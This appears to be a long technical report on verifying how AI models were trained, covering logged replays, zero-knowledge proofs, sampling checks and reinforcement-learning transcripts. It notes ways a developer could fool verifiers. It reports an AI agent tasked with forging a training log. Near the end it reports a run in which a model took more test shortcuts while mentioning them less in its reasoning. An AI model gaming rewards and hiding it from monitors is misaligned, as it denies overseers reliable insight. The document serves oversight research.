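Replaying an update immediately, on the same chips and with the same program, avoids most of the rounding problems of a later replay, but hardware faults remain a problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run like Llama's has 100 to 1,000 silent errors. If each spoiled a different update and the logger replayed 1% of updates, an honest run would have at best a 37% chance of a clean log, and the rules reject a log with a single failed replay. The proof also treats an aborted run as a failure, so that a developer can't keep restarting until the random draw misses the false updates. But Llama's training broke down unexpectedly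 about every three hours. A version for large runs would need a safe way to resume, and some allowance for faults that developers couldn't use to excuse false updates.

### What the verifier needs

The verifier can check the log on a single core of an ordinary processor, reading it as it arrives. It confirms that the signatures are valid, that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended, and that the replays passed. It then projects the released model's weights onto the same directions and looks for the result in the log.

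This last check requires the final weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier also has the starting state. If the model's weights are public, the verifier can find out whether a given text was in the training data. To show that the developer used a text it claims to have used, Liu and Sharma also require the training data to be public. A company that keeps its weights secret could bring them to a trusted cluster for the comparison. The cluster could be a single ordinary computer, because it wouldn't have to repeat any training.

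The log covers only what happened after the starting state, so the verifier must still confirm that the starting weights came from a public random generator, or ask for a log of the earlier training.

### How strong is the seal?

All of this depends on the sealed program. Liu and Sharma assume in their formal proof that the logger attests to its work by a cryptographically secure method. One candidate is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that it did so correctly. This is slow, even though the proof would only have to cover the logger's work, not the training.

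The version Liu and Sharma tested uses "white-box" cryptography instead, which scrambles a program so that the secret keys inside it are hard to find. They assume that the developer can't imitate the sealed program, copy its code out for use elsewhere, or alter it without spoiling the log. A developer who could do any of these things could write a perfect log of a run that never took place.

They also assume a developer with less power than a large company or a state would have. Their opponent controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but only with an ordinary user's rights. A state would own the whole machine, so it could change the operating system and the chip drivers to return false results to the logger. It could also copy the sealed program and spend months taking the copies apart.

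Part of the logger runs in the same Python environment as the developer's own code, which could try to replace the logger's functions. The system checks these functions each time it calls them and refuses certain risky commands. Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort" and have not had a full security audit. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This result is mildly reassuring for a public leaderboard of research models, where a cheat stands to gain some prestige, but it is very little evidence that the logger would withstand an intelligence agency protecting a national AI project.

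The logger could run in a trusted execution environment or on a separate guarded processor, and the seal would then be as strong as that hardware. The replays would still use the developer's AI chips, so the verifier would also have to protect the connection to those chips. The developer could also keep ordinary checkpoints for replay in a trusted cluster. If a segment with a valid log failed its replay there, and neither rounding nor a hardware fault explained the mismatch, the verifier would have reason to suspect that someone had broken the seal.

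## Can zero-knowledge proofs check training without revealing it?

With a trusted cluster or a sealed program, each side has to worry that the other has tampered with the equipment. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. After carrying out a secret calculation, a developer produces a file, the proof, that lets anyone confirm the calculation is correct without learning the data that went into it. Checking the file usually takes seconds or less, but producing it can take a thousand times as long as the calculation itself.

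### What a proof guarantees

Every zero-knowledge proof has a public statement and a secret that makes the statement true. For training, a developer might publish hashes of the data, the starting weights and the final model. The statement would then be that training on the hashed data turned the hashed starting weights into the hashed model. The secret would be the data, the weights and all the intermediate results.

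*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three properties the proof needs. Completeness means that if the statement is true and the developer follows the procedure, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a developer has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the secret except that the statement is true.

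Soundness covers only the statement being proved, so the verifier still needs, as with replay, rules about random starting weights and separate evidence that the chips carried out this run.

### A training step in whole numbers

Most proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. Nothing gets rounded, so the order of additions doesn't matter. To use such a system, the developer scales the decimals in a training step up to whole numbers. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.2, for example, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. Multiplied by 100, these four numbers are 10, 20, 50 and 48, and the update has to satisfy

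$$100 \cdot 48 = 100 \cdot 50 - 10 \cdot 20$$

The developer needs equations like this for every operation in the step, and proves that it has numbers that satisfy them all. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to write with additions and multiplications, so the two sides agree on a table of inputs and outputs for them, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications. For $n = 16{,}384$, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, that is 4.4 trillion. Checking a product is much cheaper. If $C = AB$, then for any column of numbers $r$,

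$$A(Br) = Cr$$

and testing this takes only about $3n^2$ multiplications, or 800 million. Suppose the developer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the verifier picks $r = (1, 3)$. Then $Br$ is $(2, 16)$, and both $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are $(34, 70)$. If the developer had written 11 instead of the 10 in the top row, $Cr$ would start with 37. An error could escape only if $r$ happened to cancel it, which almost never happens when the verifier picks at random from billions of numbers. Mathematicians call this test Freivalds' algorithm.

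Many current systems use a related method called sum-check. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The verifier sends a random number, and the developer replies with a short formula that reduces the sum to one half as long. After 14 such rounds, a sum of 16,384 terms is reduced to a single value, which the verifier compares with the developer's commitment. A false total would have to escape detection in every round. The developer masks its replies so that they reveal nothing, and it can compute the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a file anyone can check later.

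Matrix products take up most of the training, but because of these shortcuts they don't necessarily take up most of the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured six proof systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* and found that no single step dominated in all of them. In one system, opening the commitments took 47% of the time for a text of 64 tokens but 26% for 2,048 tokens, and table lookups took 27 to 39%. In Liang and colleagues' system, softmax, a function in the attention layers that uses exponentials, took 56 to 64%. The shortcuts stop working when a proof has to follow the chip's rounding, so matrix products then dominate again.

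### From a thousand weights to 13 billion

According to Liang and colleagues, Garg and colleagues produced the first practical proofs of training in 2023. These covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The next systems proved single training steps of image classifiers, and VeriLoRA extended proofs of training to language models in 2026.

| System | Model | Weights | What one proof covers | Proving time |
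|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | The whole training | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitments |
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | One step | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | One step | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language models | 3 to 13 billion, nearly all of them fixed | One fine-tuning step | 2 to 4 minutes |

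Another system, zkDL, proved the training of image networks with tens of millions of weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

At Kaizen's speed, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years. A developer that had saved its checkpoints could prove many steps at once, but the total work would be the same. That estimate is for VGG-11, which has only a 40,000th as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

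VeriLoRA can prove a training step of a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on one chip, but the step is from LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The developer commits to the fixed weights once, which takes 3 to 9 minutes, and reuses the commitment at every step. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, found that opening the fixed weights of the 13-billion-weight model took about 12 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time to open the intermediate results rose from 7 to 68 seconds. In ordinary training all the weights change at every step, so the developer would need a new commitment each time.

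Memory is a problem too. Proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 TB of chip memory in total. The work fits on an 80 GB chip only because the program goes through the layers one at a time.

Xia and colleagues describe a system called VFT that combines the proofs of all the fine-tuning steps into one certificate, so a verifier doesn't have to check a separate file for each step. VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips.

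Zero-knowledge proofs probably multiply the computing needed to run a finished model by a factor in the low thousands. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the factor was about 500,000, also for running a model rather than training one. They divided the ordinary speed of a model with 13 billion weights, 668 tokens per second, by the speed of a system called zkLLM, which they took to be one token per 803 seconds. But according to Xia and colleagues, the 803 seconds covered a text of 2,048 tokens, which a chip of the same type should be able to read in well under a second. A factor in the low thousands would fit VeriLoRA, whose proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the steps themselves. Even at a factor of 1,000, proving a \$100 million training run would cost \$100 billion.

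### A design for a 405-billion-weight model

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a verifier doesn't need a proof of every operation. They also object that existing systems prove the wrong calculation. Developers train with 16-bit and 32-bit decimals, which the chip rounds as it goes, but these systems prove a calculation on scaled whole numbers. The chips never did that calculation, and its result won't match the recorded checkpoint. The difference may not matter for a chatbot's answer, but it does for a training transcript, because the verifier wants to know whether the recorded calculation took place.

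Their design, published in June 2026, is meant for models like Llama 3.1 405B. The developer first writes a specification of one training step, which lists the layers, the number formats, the order of additions, the communication between chips and how the program chooses its batches. The verifier sees only a hash of the specification. The verifier can work out the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not the rest of the architecture. Baker and colleagues had criticised earlier proof systems for revealing the architecture, which developers often guard as closely as the weights.

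If the verifier asks about a step, the developer runs it again and passes the results to a public checking program. The program confirms that the results match the hashes published during training and recomputes a small sample of the results. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces the proof. The developer still needs the stored transcript to rerun the step, so the proof doesn't replace it.

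To follow the chip's arithmetic, the program splits each decimal into a sign, a whole number and a power of two. For example, 0.15625 is $160 \cdot 2^{-10}$ and 3 is $192 \cdot 2^{-6}$. Multiplying the whole numbers and adding the exponents gives $30{,}720 \cdot 2^{-16}$, or 0.46875. More equations check that the running total is rounded the way the chip rounds it. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations in total. Some functions are easier because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the result for each.

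Freivalds' algorithm doesn't work here because computing $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ adds numbers in different orders, so the rounding differs and even a correctly computed product would fail the test. The program instead recomputes individual entries exactly as the chip did. One of the products in each layer has about 33.6 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens. The verifier picks 4,605 of these entries at random after the developer has published the hashes, so the program recomputes only one entry in 7,300.

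### The first step, sampled steps and a running total

The design uses these checks in three kinds of proof, the first of which comes at the start of the run. Once the developer has committed to its data, starting weights and specification, the verifier draws random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the result follows from the specification. The developer couldn't have prepared this step in advance, so the proof ties the specification to a working training program. It doesn't show that the starting weights were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan an extension to prove this, but haven't yet worked out the exact rules for generating the weights.

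During or after the run, the verifier can ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps. An earlier system, *VeriML*, also generates proofs for randomly selected training iterations, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). In the new design, each layer's output must have the same hash as the next layer's input, and each step must start with the weights the previous step produced. The developer can combine the proofs of many layers and steps into one file of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

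The developer can also commit to limits before training and prove that it has stayed within them. For total computing power, each step's proof includes a running total:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{step}(t), \qquad F(t) \leq F_{max}$$

For a model with 405 billion weights, a training step on 16 million tokens adds about $3.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations to the total. If the limit were $10^{25}$ operations, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof after about 257,000 such steps. Other limits could rule out a certain type of training, or cap the share of the data that a public program classifies as dangerous.

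The running total uses the declared size of the model, so a developer might try to train a larger one, use more data or take more steps than it declared. If the weight matrices are larger than declared, their hash tree has the wrong shape, which shows up as soon as the verifier has the developer open one weight. Extra steps appear in the network taps' count of messages. Extra data takes a few random checks to detect. If the developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ checks of the inputs catch it with probability

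$$P = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that trained on twice the data it declared, while the same chance of catching one that used 10% more takes 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing a computing limit this way would cost \$15,000 to \$25,000, far less than a general check of the whole run. This is the most convincing use of their design, since a developer has to cheat on a large scale to gain much extra computing power.

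### What the design would cost

The paper estimates that the developer's training would become 2 to 10% more expensive. Most of that comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable, and hashing the intermediate results adds another 0.5 to 1.5%. The proofs come on top. For a run of 100,000 steps, the paper suggests this mix:

| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost of one proof | Number of proofs |
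|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | \$12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | \$60 | 500 |
| Six neighbouring layers | 11 minutes | \$360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | \$14,000 | 10 |

Together, these proofs would cost about \$326,000, or 0.33% of a \$100 million training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a deployable prototype could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

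These are estimates for a design that nobody has built. The researchers measured only the slowdown from repeatable calculations, and on a much smaller model. They assume that one chip can prove a million equations per second, which they say may be optimistic. The figure of 90 equations per multiplication and addition could also be anywhere from 50 to 150.

The batch size matters even more. The table gives the cost of a whole step on 2,048 tokens, but Llama's later batches had 16 million. Every entry in a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. Recomputing 4,605 entries for each of the seven large weight matrices in every layer would take more than 200 times as many equations as the paper's estimate for the whole step, and cost about \$3 million. The verifier could save money by checking only some of the partial sums from individual chips, but that would give the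 developer another place to hide changes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude lower than the estimate by Baker and colleagues. Most of that reduction comes from checking less. Baker and colleagues' factor of 500,000 is for proving every operation, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' 2 to 10% is the overhead of preparing a run so that the developer can later prove a few samples of it.

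### What the samples miss

If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 4,605 is almost certain to include a false one, because the chance of missing them all is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. The chance of detection falls quickly as the share of false entries gets smaller. The program checks only 500 entries of each attention output, because these take much longer to recompute.

| Share of entries changed | Chance of detection with 4,605 entries | With 500 entries |
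|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 5% |

In a product with 33.6 million entries, 0.01% is more than 3,000 numbers. Nobody knows how much a developer could achieve by altering so few, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem. Checking ten times as many entries would give the same protection against changes to a tenth as many, but would take about ten times as much work.

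To catch a false step, the verifier also has to pick it. The paper's security analysis assumes proofs of 1,000 steps, which would miss a developer that falsified 1% of all steps only about once in 23,000 cases. But at \$14,000 each, 1,000 whole-step proofs would cost \$14 million. The ten whole-step proofs in the cheaper mix would have only a 10% chance of including one of those false steps. The thousands of smaller proofs improve the odds, but each covers just one operation or a few layers. If the developer falsified a single step in a run as long as Llama's, even 1,000 proofs would find it less than 0.1% of the time. A zero-knowledge proof is very strong evidence about the entries it covers, but it has the same sampling problem as replay.

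### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Backpropagation is the part of a training step that computes the gradient, working backward from the loss through the layers. Kaizen gives a zero-knowledge proof of it for a network with 10.1 million weights, and zkDL does so for networks of similar size or larger. Both handle image networks and use scaled whole numbers. Nobody has proved backpropagation for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note. They also write at one point that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a million weights or more, which is wrong if taken literally, given the Kaizen and zkDL results.

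The researchers want someone to prove a training step of a transformer with at least a million weights, with gradients that match the chip's results to the last bit. They call this the riskiest part of their plan, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the whole system. They are aiming for models with about 400 billion weights.

The base design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. Several of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, work this way. The developer would have to commit to which parts each token went through and prove that the network selected those parts. Each type of chip also needs its own equations.

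### Proofs that allow for rounding

If sum-check could tolerate rounding errors, the program wouldn't have to recompute single entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this could reduce the computation their proofs need by a factor of 10 to 100. Bitan and colleagues took the first step in 2025 with a version of sum-check for approximate numbers. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extended it to whole calculations made up of additions and multiplications.

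Tolerating errors makes a false formula harder to catch. With exact whole numbers, a false formula agrees with the true one at only a few points out of billions, so a random test exposes it. With decimals, though, it can be nearly right over a wide range. Suppose the two formulas differ by $0.01 \cdot (x - 0.5)$, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.001. The false formula then passes for every $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. A cheating developer could also shrink its error a little in every round until the verifier accepts it.

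Das and colleagues use two limits, $\Delta_0$ and a larger $\Delta$. The verifier always accepts an honest result within $\Delta_0$ of the exact value and very probably rejects any result more than $\Delta$ away. There is no guarantee for results in between. To stop errors from shrinking unnoticed, they set the tolerance for each stage by working backward from the final check of the inputs. They also choose the random test points from a circle in the complex numbers, where they can control how small a difference may become.

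The result is theoretical and still far from usable for training. In the proven bound, the number of digits between $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta$ grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the calculation. A training step is a very deep calculation, so an honest developer would need far more precision than 16-bit numbers provide, or the verifier would have to accept large errors. A better bound might narrow the gap. The method also proves only that a result is close to the exact answer, while the design for the 405-billion-weight model proves which rounded numbers the chip produced. As in a replay with a tolerance, a verifier that accepts close results has to consider what a dishonest developer could hide in the difference.

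### Proving a score instead of a history

Liang and colleagues published a system called zkLLMPoT in October 2026. It proves how well a finished model performs, regardless of how it was trained, so the proof doesn't involve backpropagation. The developer and the verifier first agree on the architecture, a scoring method and a range of acceptable scores. The verifier chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the reported score.

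The score can be the model's average loss, the difference in loss between two groups of texts, or a measure of how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Since the proof covers only one run of the model, it takes the same time whether training took a thousand steps or a million.

For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and an estimated 131 seconds with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. Committing to the larger model would take about half an hour, but the developer has to do it only once. Liang and colleagues got the 131 seconds by timing the main types of operation separately on artificial inputs, estimating some of the times from these measurements, and adding them up, rather than by timing a complete proof. Their proofs also apply to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, so its score can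 differ slightly from the original's.

They call the system a "proof of training", but a good score doesn't show which data the developer used, how much computing power it needed or whether it started from someone else's model. The system could still help check a transcript. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests need only the model's loss on certain documents at two neighbouring checkpoints, and zkLLMPoT could prove those losses without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, testing 100 texts of 512 tokens at two checkpoints for each of 975 segments would take about 7,100 chip-hours, not counting the commitments or the held-out texts, which is a feasible amount of computing for a verifier. But the verifier has to know the texts, so this would work only for training data that the developer is willing to show.

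### Questions about a hidden dataset

A developer can also prove facts about its training data while keeping the data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how ZkAudit does this in two stages. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Later, an auditor can send a program that computes something from the data or the weights, such as how many documents come from a certain website or what share of them contains medical records. The developer runs the program and returns the answer with a proof that it ran correctly on the committed data or weights.

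The first stage takes the most computation. ZkAudit needs five and a half minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, so this stage would be too slow for a large language model. Without it, the answers are still true of the committed dataset, but the developer may have trained on a different one. The verifier would then need another way to check that the model was trained on the committed dataset, such as replaying segments of training in a trusted cluster.

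Sampling keeps the second stage affordable even for very large datasets. Suppose the rules limit how much of the data a public classifier may flag as dangerous. The developer opens randomly chosen documents inside the proof and runs the classifier on them there, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the number of documents needed is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

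where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable underestimate of the flagged share and $\delta$ the chance of exceeding it. To have a 99% chance of underestimating the share by no more than one percentage point, the verifier needs about 23,000 documents, however many the dataset contains. With a classifier of about a billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, at the speeds that Liang and colleagues report, the proofs would take roughly 300 chip-hours.

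A newspaper that wants to know whether its own articles are in the data needs more than a sample. The developer can sort the hashes of its documents before putting them into a Merkle tree. If an article's hash is 57 and two neighbouring entries are 41 and 63, the article can't be in the dataset. The developer can prove that such neighbours exist without revealing them, but it would also have to prove that it sorted the tree correctly. It can repeat the check for every item in a protected collection and report only the number of matches.

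Counting matches this way finds only exact copies. If a web scraper left a menu at the top of an article, the hash would be different, and the developer could produce a valid proof that the article is absent even though its text is in the training data. Hashing short passages instead of whole documents would find more of these copies but would require a far larger tree. The newspaper also has to show its articles to the developer. If it wants to keep them secret, neither side has all the data needed for the proof, and the two would have to use other cryptographic methods to compute the overlap jointly.

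## Do these methods work for reinforcement learning?

Most of the checks described so far assume that the developer can fix the training data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of that data during training, so the developer can't publish a hash of it beforehand. A verifier can still replay an update if the developer has kept the answers used in it, but also needs evidence that the declared model produced them.

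Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the reasoning abilities of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still counted pre-training as the largest block of training computation, but described reinforcement learning as increasingly important for the most advanced models. Their zero-knowledge design does not yet cover reinforcement learning. In 2023, Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to data that doesn't exist yet, and Choi and colleagues stated that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

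### What one update depends on

The training program gives the model a task, such as a maths problem, and samples several answers. A reward program then scores each one. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, using a method called GRPO, which compares answers to the same task. In the usual form of GRPO, an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the "advantage"

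$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If a faulty test accepts one of the wrong answers, these numbers become 1.29 and −0.77. One grading error therefore changes how strongly the update uses all eight answers.

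If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model can't learn from comparing them, so developers often discard such groups. The transcript should include the discarded answers, because otherwise a verifier can't distinguish a harmless filter from hand-picking. The computing power used to generate them also counts toward the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so a developer that discards three of every four answers uses more operations for generation than for training.

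Besides the usual data, settings and checkpoints, the transcript needs these records:

| Record | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Tasks and versions of their environments | A changed test or simulated computer can change the reward |
| All answers, with the version of the weights that generated each | They are the training data |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | They determine which of many possible answers the model gives |
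| Outputs of tools, such as search results | The rest of the answer depends on them |
| Reward code, any grader model, and the exact text each received | They determine what the training encourages |
| Reference model | Many methods penalise a model for drifting too far from this frozen copy |
| Number of updates between generation and training | The weights may have changed in the meantime |

The last record matters because developers often generate answers and update weights in parallel. For INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines around the world generated the answers and fetched new weights while training continued. The training program calculated each answer's probability with the weights at the start of the update, not the older weights that had generated it. A verifier would need the newer version to replay the update and the older one to check the answer.

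Those probabilities also affect which tokens in an answer contribute to the update. Methods such as GRPO compare each token's current probability with an earlier one and ignore the token if the ratio has moved too far in the direction the update pushes it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a proof would have to check this condition separately for every sampled token.

### Mostly weights, again

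INTELLECT-2's weights take up 64 GB at two bytes each. To estimate the size of a full record, suppose that each update uses 4,000 answers of 8,000 tokens, and that the run has 1,000 updates. (These three numbers are round figures for illustration, not Prime Intellect's own.)

| What the developer keeps | Per update | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, at 4 bytes per token | 128 MB | 128 GB |
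| Fingerprints for checking the answers, at 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 258 MB | 258 GB |
| Weights | 64 GB | 64 TB |

At the storage price Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, storing 64 TB would cost about \$40,000 a year, and storing the same number of versions of a model with 405 billion weights would cost about \$500,000 a year. Keeping every version is therefore much more affordable than in pre-training, as long as the run has thousands of updates rather than a million. Discarded answers and long tool outputs would add to the total.

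Prime Intellect's relay servers, which distributed the weights, kept only the last five versions, or 320 GB, to save disk space. Anyone who wanted to check an older answer would need a copy of the weights from elsewhere. The developer could save a full checkpoint every 50 updates, which would take about 9 TB in this example, and recompute the versions in between. But unless the replay is exact, the recomputed weights will differ slightly from the ones that generated the answers.

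### Committing one batch at a time

When data arrives in portions, Choi and colleagues' method derives a new seed from the dataset for each portion, but this offers only limited help in reinforcement learning. The seed prevents forged batches only if the developer fixes the data before it knows the weights. In reinforcement learning, the developer already has the current weights when it assembles the next batch. It could write text that pushes the weights in a chosen direction and record it as the model's own answers. Shuffling the batch wouldn't prevent this, since an update averages over all the answers in it.

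Publishing a hash of each batch before the update is still useful, because it prevents the developer from replacing the answers later. But the verifier also has to check where the answers came from.

### Did the declared model write this?

Prime Intellect checked its contributors' answers using a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). A model has to generate an answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the answer can run all its tokens through the network at once. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, this makes checking an answer up to 100 times as fast as generating it.

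For every 32 tokens, the generating machine records a fingerprint of the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the network calculates the next token. The fingerprint uses only the 128 largest numbers, because rounding affects them least. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the power of two that the computer uses in storing each number matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

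To save space, TOPLOC stores a formula instead of the numbers and their positions. Two points determine a straight line, so a machine can record the value 5 at position 1 and the value 8 at position 2 as $3x + 2$. TOPLOC uses a longer formula that passes through 128 points. The verifier recomputes the hidden state, puts the positions of its largest numbers into the formula, and compares the results with those numbers. A fingerprint for 32 tokens takes 258 bytes, while the full hidden states for those tokens would take 262 KB in an 8-billion-weight model.

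The check accepts up to 38 mismatched powers of two among the 128 values if the remaining digits are close enough. Ong and colleagues tested it on three models with about 8 to 10 billion weights. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, and raised no false alarms when the verifier used a different type of chip or different attention kernels. In INTELLECT-2, making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

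This is the most practical of the remedies, but it has to meet a stricter standard in a training transcript. Neighbouring versions of a model in reinforcement learning differ by only one small update, and a tolerance wide enough for rounding may not distinguish them. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the declared model generated the answer. A contributor could generate it with a model that needs less compute, then run it once through the declared model to get a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check the probability the declared model assigns to each token. Most tokens in an honest answer have high probabilities, while an answer from a substitute model also has a cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero.

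Prime Intellect was checking strangers who might want to save computing power, whereas a regulator would be checking the developer, which could cheat by choosing which genuine answers to train on. If the developer generates 64 answers to a task and keeps 16, it can choose them in almost 500 trillion ways. Every answer would have a valid fingerprint, but the developer could consistently choose those that teach the model something forbidden.

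### Fixing the tasks and the dice

To prevent this kind of selection, the developer can commit to the tasks, the reward code and the random seeds before the run. The starting weights and seeds then determine the first answers, the reward code scores them, and the scores determine the update. The updated weights and the next seeds determine the next answers, and so on. In principle, this restores advance commitment, because the developer has fixed the rules that produce the data before it knows the data.

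INTELLECT-2 used a fixed seed to choose each contributor's tasks. The seed was the machine's address multiplied by the step number, plus the number of answers the contributor had already submitted for that step. This prevented contributors from picking easy problems, and Prime Intellect could recompute the selection. A fixed seed can also be used to check the words of an answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the program picks "yes" for random numbers below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.73, the next word has to be "no", and the verifier can check this during the same quick pass through the network.

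Rounding differences can change the chosen word when the random number is very close to the boundary. If the seed produces 0.60005 and the verifier's chip calculates a probability of 60.01% for "yes", the two machines choose different words. Without exact repeatability, the verifier must accept either word in such cases, which gives the developer some choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a similar tolerance could let someone hide about 0.1 bits per token in a chatbot's answers. At that rate, the 32 million tokens in the example above would give the developer about 3.2 million bits of choice in each update. It is unclear how far the developer could use this to steer a model. Exactly repeatable calculations would remove this choice, though they can slow training considerably.

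Running generation and training in parallel also gives a developer room to choose which answers are used in training. Even with fixed seeds, an answer depends on which version of the weights the machine had loaded, and each batch depends on which answers arrived in time. A developer could delay answers it doesn't want until they are out of date, then discard them. A strict rule to prevent this could assign each answer to a version of the weights and an update in advance, but training would then have to wait for the slowest machine.

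### Websites, people and slow computers

A verifier can recompute a reward that comes from a fixed rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend starting with maths and programming tasks, where software can check the answer. INTELLECT-2 used such tasks. The developer still has to save the test environment and its time limits, because a program that takes 9.9 seconds on one computer may exceed a ten-second limit on another.

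A live website can't be replayed, so if a model searches the web during training, the developer has to save every page it receives. The verifier can then confirm that the answer follows from the saved page, but not that the website showed that page on that day. A device that hashes the data centre's incoming traffic could provide some evidence of that. The developer could also replace the live web with a fixed archive, though the model would then get less practice with changing pages.

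Human ratings can't be recomputed either, since the same person may judge the same answer differently a month later. A verifier could ask new raters to judge a sample of the answers and check whether they agree with the recorded ratings about as often as raters normally agree with each other. This would expose ratings that were made up wholesale, but probably not a small, consistent bias.

Developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the main model's answers. In that case the ratings are an ordinary dataset, and the developer can commit to them before training the reward model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would give the reward model its own transcript and commitment, which the main model's transcript would refer to.

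### A penalty in the wrong place

An accident at Google illustrates why the transcript should include the reward code as well as the scores. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that one training run had a penalty for taking shortcuts, and that Google accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it gets a high score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing a program that only works on the test cases.

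Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details of the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

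If a developer had stored only the answers and scores from such a run, a verifier could replay every update successfully and still miss the mistake. Reading the model's reasoning would mislead the verifier, because the model would seem to be cheating less. A written description of the training wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since it would describe the penalty the developer meant to apply. With the reward code and the exact text it received, the verifier could score a sample of answers with and without the reasoning. If the scores differed, the reasoning had affected the reward.

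### Records that lead back to other models

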